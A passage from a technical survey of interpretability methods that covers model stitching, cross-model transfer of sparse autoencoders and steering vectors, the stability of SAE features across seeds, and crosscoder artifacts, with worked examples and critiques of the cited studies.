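3. Put a small map T between the two halves. It is usually affine, T(h) = Ah + b. In a convolutional network, the same A and b apply at every position in the image.
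4. Train only A and b, so that the joined network classifies images correctly.
5. Compare the test accuracy of the joined network, g_late(T(f_early(x))), with the receiver's own accuracy.

An affine map cannot do much recognition by itself, so if accuracy stays high, the sender must supply information that the receiver's late layers can use. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found that stitching together networks trained on the same task in different ways lowers accuracy only slightly. They inferred that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations, and expected stitching to fail between networks with very different representations. Supporters of the method also argued that when a sender raises accuracy above the receiver's own, stitching shows that its representation is better and not merely different, which CKA cannot show.

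In 2022, Hernandez and others joined late layers of one classifier to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy. This was surprising because early and late layers should do different jobs. The researchers still held that two representations encode similar information, in some sense, if they can serve similar purposes.

### Colours and noise in a digit classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this inference with networks they knew to be different. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and gave each digit its own colour, so a network could classify the images by shape or by colour. They trained one network on images where only the shape predicted the label, and another on images where only the colour did. Then they stitched the colour network into the shape network, using the images where both cues worked. At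 every layer they tried, the joined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, even though its own task didn't require it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on grey digits, with each of the ten colours sharing a label with one of the ten digits. They trained and tested the map on the colour patches, which contain no shapes. The receiver alone classified 99% of digits correctly, and the joined network classified 100% of the colour patches correctly, wherever they joined the two. The receiver's late layers served only as ten output channels for the ten colours, so this result does not mean that the sender helped the receiver to recognise digits.

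In the next experiment, Smith and colleagues replaced the sender network with ten random vectors, one for each class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. Once the map was trained, the digit classifier labeled the mapped vectors with 100% accuracy. With 1,000 random clusters and a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, accuracy was between 97% and 100% at the four later joining points, compared with 76% for the classifier on ImageNet images. At the two earliest points it was below 5%, though Smith and colleagues suspect longer training would have helped.

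### How a map can relabel classes

The noise experiment works because an affine map can send a few well-separated clusters almost anywhere. Suppose the sender's activations form one tight cluster per class, with centres m₁, …, mₖ. Let t₁, …, tₖ be activations that the receiver assigns to classes 1 to k. If the centres are linearly independent, there is always a matrix A with

A mᵢ = tᵢ for every class i

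For example, suppose the sender represents red as (1, 0) and green as (0, 1), while the receiver represents the digit 0 as (2, 1) and the digit 1 as (1, 3). The matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 3) turns red into 0 and green into 1. If we swap its columns, it turns red into 1 and green into 0. Nothing in the sender's representation favors either matrix, so the choice between them depends on the training labels.

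Each activation differs from its cluster's centre by a small vector e. The map turns mᵢ + e into tᵢ + Ae, which the receiver still classifies correctly if Ae is small. Tight clusters are therefore enough for high accuracy, whatever the clusters represent. Smith and colleagues checked this by adding more noise to the random clusters, and accuracy fell as the clusters became harder to separate.

They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with shifted labels, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially in the later layers. The classifier can tell 7s from 8s, so it must represent them differently, which means the map had joined activations with different meanings.

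The experiments with plain patches, noise and shifted labels give the map a different task from the receiver's, and Bansal and others did not do this. The experiment with coloured digits stays within their procedure, but the sender there may have leaked information about shape. Together, the experiments show that high accuracy after stitching is evidence that the sender separates the classes, but not of how it does so.

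Smith and colleagues also found that accuracy does not show which representation is better. Stitching the colour network into the shape network raised accuracy, but so did stitching in the opposite direction at some layers. Even stitching the shape network to itself raised accuracy, so the map must improve the classification as well as translate between coordinates.

### Matching activations instead of labels

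Relabelling is possible because the usual training rewards the map only for the final answer. The obvious alternative is direct matching, which fits the map to the receiver's own activations for the same inputs:

- **Training on the task** minimises the average loss of g_late(T(f_early(x))) against the label of x.
- **Direct matching** minimises the average distance |T(f_early(x)) − g_early(x)|.

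Direct matching uses no labels. In the experiment with shifted labels, it would send a 7 to the receiver's activation for a 7.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two methods on ten convolutional networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They repeated the test of Kornblith and colleagues, which asks whether a method can find the corresponding layer in a network trained from another seed. They also added an easier test, in which they stitched each network to itself and asked whether every layer was most similar to itself. The table shows how often each method chose the right layer:

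| Method | Same network, convolutional | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, convolutional | Different seeds, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

When a map was trained on the task, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity started this training from the direct-matching solution, which passed the easier test every time, so the training caused the failure. No method did well on transformers trained from different seeds, where guessing would succeed about 8% of the time.

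They suspected that training the map on the task produces activations unlike any that the receiver normally has. To check, they trained a detector for each layer to tell normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases the detector could separate the stitched activations from the receiver's own almost perfectly, even though the stitched model's accuracy remained high. This sometimes happened even when they joined a layer to itself and started the map as the identity. Direct matching kept the activations normal wherever it gave a high similarity.

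Researchers disagree about what a failed stitch means. Balogh and Jelasity regard failure after training on the task as good evidence that two representations are dissimilar, because any map that performed the task would have counted as a success. Smith and colleagues object that training may have missed a map that exists. Direct matching has an exact least-squares solution, but it treats all errors of the same size alike, so a small error can ruin the result if it lies along a direction that the later layers amplify.

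### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Direct matching can also mislead when two cues always occur together. If every image of a 0 is red, a sender that uses only colour puts all the 0s in one cluster. Direct matching maps this cluster to the average of the receiver's activations for 0s. In the receiver's deep layers, activations for the same class lie close together, so the average is close to the activation for each image.

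In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a sender on CIFAR-10 photographs containing coloured pixels that revealed the class. The sender did only slightly better than guessing on ordinary photographs. Yet in the deep layers, every standard way of fitting the map, including direct matching, made it look very similar to an ordinary classifier.

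Their remedy is to fit the map on images that the sender cannot distinguish from the originals:

1. Take a training image x and record the sender's activation at the joining point.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activation is almost the same. This gives a new image x′ for which |f_early(x′) − f_early(x)| / |f_early(x)| is close to zero.
3. Fit the map on the new images, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target.
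4. Test the joined network on ordinary images.

Suppose that x shows a cat and has a red pixel in the corner. If the sender depends only on the pixel, x′ must contain the pixel but need not contain the cat. The receiver would then not be expected to respond to x′ as a cat, so the map learns to send this activation away from the receiver's representation of a cat and fails on real cats. If the two models depend on the same features, the receiver responds to x′ much as it does to x, and the map still works. The target has to come from the receiver because x′ keeps the label of x, so training on labels would hide whether the models depend on the same features.

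With this method, the similarity between the pixel-reading sender and the ordinary classifier quickly fell to chance. Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested models that had never seen such pixels, so only the map could learn the cue. Standard stitching used the cue, while the new method greatly reduced its use, often to nearly zero.

The method may be too strict for some purposes. The new images start as noise and need not resemble photographs, so two models could respond differently to them even if they agree on all ordinary images. Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes scored as more similar to one another than ordinary networks did, which suggests that a low score partly reflects quirks produced by ordinary training. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no true value of functional similarity to check against.

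### Language models of different sizes

In language models, researchers use fitted maps mainly to reuse tools from one model in another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They used direct matching in both directions, with a penalty if an activation did not return to its starting point after a round trip. The table shows the loss on ordinary text when the first half of one model feeds the second half of the other:

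| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the joined models as close to the originals. That description is fair for GPT-2, where feeding the smaller model into the larger one gives almost the same loss as the smaller model alone. For Gemma, however, the joined model's loss is 0.92 higher than the larger model's, which makes its perplexity 2.5 times as high. The larger model's second half does not improve on the smaller model alone in any case.

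The maps can carry a whole SAE from the smaller model to the larger one. We send the larger model's activation h down to the smaller model, apply the SAE there, and send the result back up. Let D be the matrix of the downward map and U the matrix of the upward map. A feature with encoder direction e then reads, apart from a constant,

e·(Dh) = (Dᵀe)·h

The feature's encoder direction e therefore becomes Dᵀe in the larger model, and its decoder direction d becomes Ud. Read and write directions need different matrices, as they do under a change of basis within one model. If the map is a rotation between spaces of equal size, U and Dᵀ are the same matrix.

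The transferred SAEs were better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. In Gemma, a transferred SAE left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. This is partly because the models differ in width. The residual stream has 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M and 768 in Pythia-160M, so a transferred SAE can read from and write to at most 512 of the 768 dimensions. The transferred SAEs were more useful as starting points for training. Training an SAE to explain about 90% of the variance in Pythia-160M took 30–50% less computation when it started from transferred weights instead of random ones, even counting the computation for the maps.

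Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M's activations for eight datasets, then applied them without retraining to activations mapped from Pythia-160M into Pythia-70M's activation space. Their average accuracy was similar to that of probes trained directly on Pythia-160M. For a probe to work, the mapping has to preserve only one direction, rather than the thousands that an SAE needs.

Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its output, transferred unevenly. To make a vector that causes Gemma to answer in a given language, Chen and colleagues subtracted the model's average activation on English text from its average on text in that language. After the mapping, some vectors worked about as well as the receiving model's own, while others hardly worked. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better, and vectors for formatting instructions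 transferred less well.

To see which SAE features transfer between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but a different subject. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and semantic otherwise. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the next word's score in each model, and correlated the two contributions. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings.

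A transferred feature can also gain a second role. One feature in GPT-2 small switches off an attention head by making it attend to the start of the text. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it does the same to one head but has the opposite effect on another.

### One rotation between seeds

Chen and colleagues allowed the map to stretch directions as well as rotate them. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether rotation alone is enough for models of the same size, using nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds. McCann trained an SAE on one model, applied it to the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation.

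Without a map, the SAE's explained variance was negative from the end of the third layer onwards, which means it did worse than predicting the average. A Procrustes map fitted to a single batch of activations raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. The symmetries of the residual stream would lead us to expect this.

The recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. McCann also studied a small two-layer transformer that tracks brackets, where the rotated activations gave an explained variance of 0.98 to 0.99. But random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations gave 0.94 to 0.98. An SAE can therefore reconstruct vectors well if they vary along the right directions by the right amounts, even if they contain none of the model's features. McCann reports this noise baseline only for the small transformer.

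A more specific test is whether each SAE feature is active on the same text in both models. The correlation between a feature's activations in two Pythia models averaged 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation, depending on the layer, and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. After rotation, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, but most features still behave quite differently in the other model. This can happen even when reconstruction is good, because the dictionary has many more directions than the stream has coordinates, so different combinations of features can add up to similar vectors.

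McCann also argues that the rotations look like random draws from all possible rotations. One piece of evidence is their distance from the identity matrix I. For a rotation R in d dimensions,

|R − I|² = 2d − 2·trace(R)

The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is close to 0 for a random rotation in many dimensions. The expected distance for d = 512 is therefore √1024 = 32.00, and the measured average was 31.99. The eigenvalues also had the same distribution as those of random rotations. These tests cannot establish that the rotations are random, because a simple reordering that moves every coordinate one place along and the last one to the front also gives a trace of 0 and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann checked separately that the rotations were not close to any reordering. The results show that the models' coordinates are about as unrelated as they could be, but not that every rotation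 is equally likely.

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with this. McCann trained a separate SAE on each model and compared the decoder directions without rotating them first. At most layers, the cosine between a feature and its best match averaged 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' coordinates are unrelated, the decoder directions should be unrelated too. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest to a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.16 with it.

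McCann concludes that decoder directions agree across seeds while encoders do not, but a simpler explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If training then changed the decoder directions only slightly, they would still match regardless of what the models represented. McCann does not state whether the SAEs shared an initialisation. Retraining them from different random weights would settle the question, since the high cosines between decoder directions should disappear if this explanation is right. Until then, the cosines are not good evidence that the models share features.

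McCann's abstract also states that the rotation transfers steering vectors, but the steering experiments apply the vectors without rotating them. In Pythia, an unrotated vector changed the other models' output distribution 1.8 to 10 times as much as it changed the original model's. McCann calls this an inverted effect, but the measure records only the size of a change, not its direction, so the vectors may simply have disrupted the other models.

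The last experiment transferred an SAE between two checkpoints of one Pythia model, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. The SAE's explained variance was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, so a coordinate axis and its rotated version had an average cosine of about 0.72. Inheriting coordinates from such an early checkpoint is therefore not enough for an SAE to transfer without a rotation. This is compatible with the earlier finding that neurons keep their order during training, because the residual stream can rotate without reordering the neurons.

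### Steering across model families

McCann's models differed only in their random seeds. Murphy and Brostow looked for rotations between language models from five families, with different developers, widths and vocabularies. They fitted the maps to J-lens vectors, the directions that most promote each word in the output, so they compared both how activations are arranged and how they affect the output.

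Before fitting any map, they measured how similarly the models arrange 1,456 words. Debiased CKA between model families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, and fell to 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The unembedding vectors alone gave 0.64, so not all of this agreement comes from the layers in between. The comparison avoids the two problems that Gröger and colleagues found in tests of the Platonic hypothesis, because debiased CKA corrects for width and the layers were chosen by fixed relative depth, not by picking the best match from many. Agreement rose with model size only up to about a billion parameters, so the results are evidence of a shared geometry but not of continuing convergence with scale.

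To test whether a rotation can carry a word's effect from one model to another, they used 17 models and 56 combinations of sender and receiver:

1. Fit a rotation to the J-lens vectors of 6,000 words.
2. Apply it to the sender's vectors for 300 other words.
3. Add each rotated vector to the receiver's residual stream, and record how the probabilities of 2,499 other words change.
4. Compute the rank correlation between these changes and those that the receiver's own vector for the same word causes.

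The maps gave these average correlations:

| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after rescaling each model's axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Best linear map between unembedding vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Murphy and Brostow state that a rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's effect. This figure is the ratio of their correlations in late layers (0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the best linear map), not a ratio of effect sizes. Both maps raised the chosen word's log-probability by 17.6 in late layers, compared with 17.3 for the receiver's own vector. The second row of the table shows that most of the remaining gap comes from differences in scale along each model's axes.

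The rotation does not make the models interchangeable. When Murphy and Brostow steered two models from different families with each model's own vector for a word, the resulting changes in other words correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. Such transfer also does not require the J-lens, since rotations fitted to ordinary activations gave a correlation of 0.81 between language models.

The results were much weaker between language models and image classifiers trained without text. For these pairs, they fitted the rotation to about 585 class names and tested it on 120 other classes. A rotated vector from a language model raised the score of the intended image class by 3.1, relative to the other classes, while the classifier's own vector raised it by 13.5. From image classifiers to language models, the figures were 3.1 and 15.7. The rotation achieved 23% and 20% of the effect of the receiving model's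 own vector. The best linear map achieved only 27% and 23%, so allowing the map to stretch directions would not have helped much.

Even this effect was only partly specific to the intended image class. About two-thirds of the rise in that class's score also appeared in closely related classes. The intended class's score rose more than any related class's score in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

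Transfer was far stronger into Qwen3-VL, a model trained on images and text together. Murphy and Brostow gave it an image of two dogs side by side, then took a language model's vector for another object, rotated it, and added it to one half of the image. In 92% of tests, the model's output placed the new object in that half only. The shared training on text may explain the difference, since it pushes the visual part of the model to represent objects in a form that matches words.

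### Controls that make a fitted map informative

A good fit on the data used for fitting shows very little, even if the map can only rotate. When Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations between language models, the match on the fitted words was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. When they shuffled the words, so that "dog" in one model was paired with an arbitrary word in the other, the match was still 0.40. With shuffled pairs, the effect on new words vanished, so the real transfer depends on the correct pairing, not on some general property of large added vectors.

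Held-out concepts must be new in meaning as well as in name, because testing a map on "dog" tests very little if "dogs" was used to fit it. Murphy and Brostow therefore split words by stem, and for image classifiers they also left out classes closely related to the test classes. Transferring a different kind of direction from those used in the fit is a harder test. In chat models, they fitted a rotation to the activations of single words and used it to transfer vectors for personality traits. On average, the transferred vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own trait vectors.

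Testing the map on held-out concepts also guards against relabelling. The colour patches succeeded because the map was trained on all ten classes, so training could assign each colour to a digit. If we fit the map on eight colours and test it on the other two, training doesn't determine which digits those two should map to.

Side effects test whether a map preserves relations between concepts. A vector for "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and by more than it does "carburettor". A map that only connects each word to its counterpart could make the right word more likely without reproducing this pattern. Athanasiadis and colleagues apply the same idea to stitching by comparing the probabilities of all classes for each image, instead of checking only whether the top class is correct.

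Restricting the map limits how much resemblance it can create. In the example of colours and digits, red and green are at right angles and the two digits are 45° apart, so no rotation could turn one pair into the other. But if a classifier's class centres all have the same length and lie at equal angles to one another, a rotation can exchange any two of them, so it could relabel the classes just as well as a general linear map.

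Statistics about which words tend to occur together in text may explain part of the transfer. Murphy and Brostow rotated GloVe vectors, which record only these statistics, into Qwen3-VL. The model then named the intended object in 51% of tests on whole images, compared with 87% for vectors from language models.

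## Comparing learned features between models

We can use a fitted map to transfer one model's dictionary of features to another model, or we can learn features in each model separately and look for matches. Learning them separately adds a source of error, because the features an SAE finds depend on its random seed. Before we attribute a mismatch to the models, we need to know how often features from two SAEs trained on the same model fail to match.

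### How well two SAEs of one model agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random initial weights. They found the best one-to-one pairing of features twice, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Cosine similarity is a valid measure here because both SAEs were trained on the same activations.

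Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Comparing an SAE with more SAEs increased the share of its features that had a match, but slowly. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

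Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. A single SAE can therefore miss features that are easy to interpret.

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between SAEs falls with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rises with longer training. They also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the public Gemma 2 SAEs started from the same seed, so the matches between layers that Balagansky and colleagues found probably depend on that shared seed.

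Two SAEs can reconstruct activations almost equally well and still have few features in common. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features had a close match there. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%.

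Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features would converge with enough data under certain conditions. These include that training comes close to the best possible solution and that the features are identifiable, meaning that all the best solutions contain the same directions, possibly in a different order.

### Stable features and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

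reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in 5% or less. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than the overlap Paulo and Belrose found, but their test also required the encoder directions to match, and they used different models.

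Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from an SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, so the researchers removed four times as many of them. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and next-token prediction far more. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable features, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

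An unstable feature may still reflect something real if several SAEs describe the same region of activation space with different axes. Suppose one SAE has three features along the coordinate axes, and another has these three:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

Both sets of features span the same three-dimensional space. But no feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

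Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accurately described the unstable features of other SAEs. Some overlap is unavoidable, because the unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the stream's dimensions, and any subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of random directions. More specific evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features by their directions, which worked almost as well on another SAE's.

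They also built artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, though this result does not prove that it causes all the instability in real models.

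The type of SAE matters too. The original type uses relu and an L1 penalty, which adds the sizes of the active features to the loss. A TopK SAE instead keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature. With about 60 active features per token, Gerasimov and colleagues measured:

| SAE type | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
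|---|---|---|---|
| Relu with L1 penalty | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

More training did not remove the problem for TopK SAEs. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of their features were still unstable.

### The baseline for a comparison between models

These results imply two baselines, because "the models share features" and "the models differ" are separate claims.

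A comparison of two models' SAEs is evidence that the models differ only if the SAEs share fewer features than two SAEs of the same model do. Suppose two SAEs of model A share 42% of their features, and an SAE of A shares 40% with an SAE of model B. The 60% without a match is little evidence that the models differ, because 58% have no match even between two SAEs of A. If the SAEs of A and B shared only 15%, variation between SAEs of the same model would not explain most of the drop from 42%.

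Agreement between two models is evidence of shared features only if it exceeds what the same method finds when there are none. Two ways to get this baseline are to shuffle the pairs and to train SAEs on a randomly initialised model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply. The features could still score highly for interpretability, so plausible descriptions cannot replace either baseline.

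Both comparisons should use SAEs with the same size, sparsity and training data, and the same rule for what counts as a match. It would also help to discard features that do not reappear in other SAEs trained on the same model before comparing the rest across models.

### Pairing features across models

The cosine rule of Paulo and Belrose does not work between independent models. If their residual streams have different widths, as in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the dot product between their decoder directions is undefined. If the widths are equal, we can calculate a cosine, but it is meaningless because the models do not share coordinates. A cosine may also be high because the SAEs started with the same random weights, as may have happened in McCann's experiment.

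**Activation correlation** avoids the problem because it compares features by their activity on the same text, as the search for universal neurons did. For example, suppose two features have these activations on six tokens:

- Feature in model A: 0, 3, 0, 0, 2, 0
- Feature in model B: 0, 5, 0, 0, 4, 1

Their correlation is 0.98, even though B's values are larger. Neither the direction of the features nor the width of the models affects the result. But the models must split the text into the same tokens, or we need a way to line up the tokens. Rare features also need a lot of text. In a sample of 22,500 tokens, a feature active once in 10,000 tokens will appear about twice, so one coincidence can produce a high correlation.

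**One-to-one assignment** finds the set of pairs with the highest total correlation, as in neuron matching. The alternative gives each feature its best match, even if several features share a partner. Paulo and Belrose found that the choice makes little difference within one model, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. It may matter more for dictionaries of different sizes. A small SAE may have one feature for punctuation where a large one has separate features for commas and full stops. One-to-one assignment can pair only one of these with the punctuation feature, leaving the other with an unrelated partner or none.

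**Comparing whole feature spaces** asks whether paired features have similar relations to one another. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this as follows:

1. Pair each feature with its most highly correlated counterpart in the other model.
2. Discard pairs that mainly respond to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs whose five top tokens have no word in common, and pairs in which several features share a partner.
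3. Put the decoder directions of the remaining pairs into two tables, in the same order.
4. Compare the tables with scores that ignore rotations, and repeat with randomly shuffled pairs.

One score, SVCCA, discards low-variance directions and then applies CCA. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, it gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA gave 0.195, which is lower but still far above the 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. The paired features therefore span similar spaces, but the distances between features in one model agree only weakly with those in the other.

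The result applies only to the roughly 10–30% of feature pairs that remained after step 2, and Lan and colleagues found that this filtering raised the scores. Shuffling the remaining pairs shows that the pairing matters, but it doesn't show that the discarded features have counterparts.

Lan and colleagues also compared features for particular topics. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, and 228 features for time had a score of 0.59. With the feature pairs shuffled, the scores were 0.15 and 0.05, so part of the higher score for emotions comes from the smaller sample. Between two Gemma models, the features for countries were not significantly more similar than shuffled pairs.

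### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder avoids the pairing step by learning one list of features for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Let h_A and h_B be the two models' activations for the same token. Each feature has an encoder direction for each model, and the crosscoder adds the two readings before applying relu:

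fᵢ = relu(eᵢᴬ·h_A + eᵢᴮ·h_B + bᵢ)

The encoder is shared in the sense that each feature has a single activation fᵢ for both models. The decoders are separate. Apart from a constant, the reconstructions are

ĥ_A = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ and ĥ_B = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty for using features:

loss = |h_A − ĥ_A|² + |h_B − ĥ_B|² + λ Σ fᵢ(|dᵢᴬ| + |dᵢᴮ|)

If a feature helps to reconstruct only model B, then a nonzero dᵢᴬ adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training should shrink it to zero. The relative lengths of the two decoder directions therefore indicate where a feature belongs:

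share of B = |dᵢᴮ| / (|dᵢᴬ| + |dᵢᴮ|)

A value near 0 suggests a feature exclusive to A, a value near 0.5 a shared feature, and a value near 1 a feature exclusive to B. Rotating either model's activations does not change these lengths, so the ratio makes sense even for independent models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a slightly different version:

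½ × [(|dᵢᴮ| − |dᵢᴬ|) / (larger of the two) + 1]

The two versions agree at 0, 0.5 and 1, but not in between:

| Length in A | Length in B | Share of B | Version of Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Minder and colleagues call a feature exclusive to B if it scores 0.9 or higher on their measure, which allows A's decoder direction to be up to a fifth as long as B's. The same cut-off on the simple share would allow only a ninth.

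Both versions depend on the scale of the activations. If B's activations are typically twice as long as A's, a perfectly shared feature may have length 1 in A and 2 in B, which gives a share of 0.67. We should rescale the two models' activations to the same typical length before training.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The ratios of the features' decoder norms in the two models formed three clear groups, with four to five thousand features exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Nearly all the shared features had decoder directions that pointed the same way in both models. These directions can be compared because a fine-tuned model starts with its base model's coordinates. But for a few thousand shared features, the directions were unrelated or opposed, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect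 that fine-tuning changed how the model uses these concepts. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret.

Researchers also use crosscoders on more than two sets of activations. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features through snapshots of a training run. In the multi-layer crosscoders studied in *fmxcoders*, decoder lengths were spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers determined whether a feature was active. This is a reason for caution in interpreting decoder lengths, which show where a feature helps with reconstruction but may not show where it is detected.

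### Why shared features can look exclusive

If a model lacks a feature, the feature's decoder length for that model should be zero. But the length can also be zero when both models have the feature, and Minder and colleagues describe two ways the L1 penalty can cause this.

They call the first problem **complete shrinkage**. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. Let the feature's activation be 1 and λ be 1. For a true length s, the best decoder length d minimises

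(s − d)² + d

The minimum is at d = s − 0.5, or at 0 if s is below 0.5. The chat model's decoder direction therefore has length 0.5, and the base model's has length 0. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the chat model's true share is 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

The other problem, **latent decoupling**, arises because the penalty adds the two decoder lengths. One shared feature with length 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty per unit of activation. Two exclusive features, each with length 1 in its own model, also add 2 when they are active together. The reconstructions are the same, so the loss is equal and training does not favor the shared feature. If the penalty used the length of both decoder directions joined into one vector, the shared feature would add only √2, or about 1.41. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it makes model-specific features easier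 to find.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take an apparently exclusive chat feature and ask how much of it they can find in the base model. Their method, latent scaling, looks for the multiple β of the feature that best fits a target y:

β minimises the sum over inputs of |β f(x) d_chat − y(x)|²

For complete shrinkage, y is the part of the activation that the other features leave unexplained. In the example, β is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the base model and 1/0.5 = 2 for the chat model. The ratio is 0.4, which exceeds the cut-off of 0.2, so the method flags the feature. For latent decoupling, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction, since other features may already reconstruct the concept there. The cut-off is higher, at 0.5, because even unrelated features overlap a little.

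Minder and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. An L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed at least one of the checks. The crosscoder also contained 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts, so not all the pairs were simple duplicates. In some cases, the two models may represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text.

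To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of tokens. BatchTopK does not directly penalize decoder length, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. It also discourages duplicates, because two exclusive features use up two of the limited number of activations it keeps, where a shared feature would use one. Most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled as exclusive passed both checks. These included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

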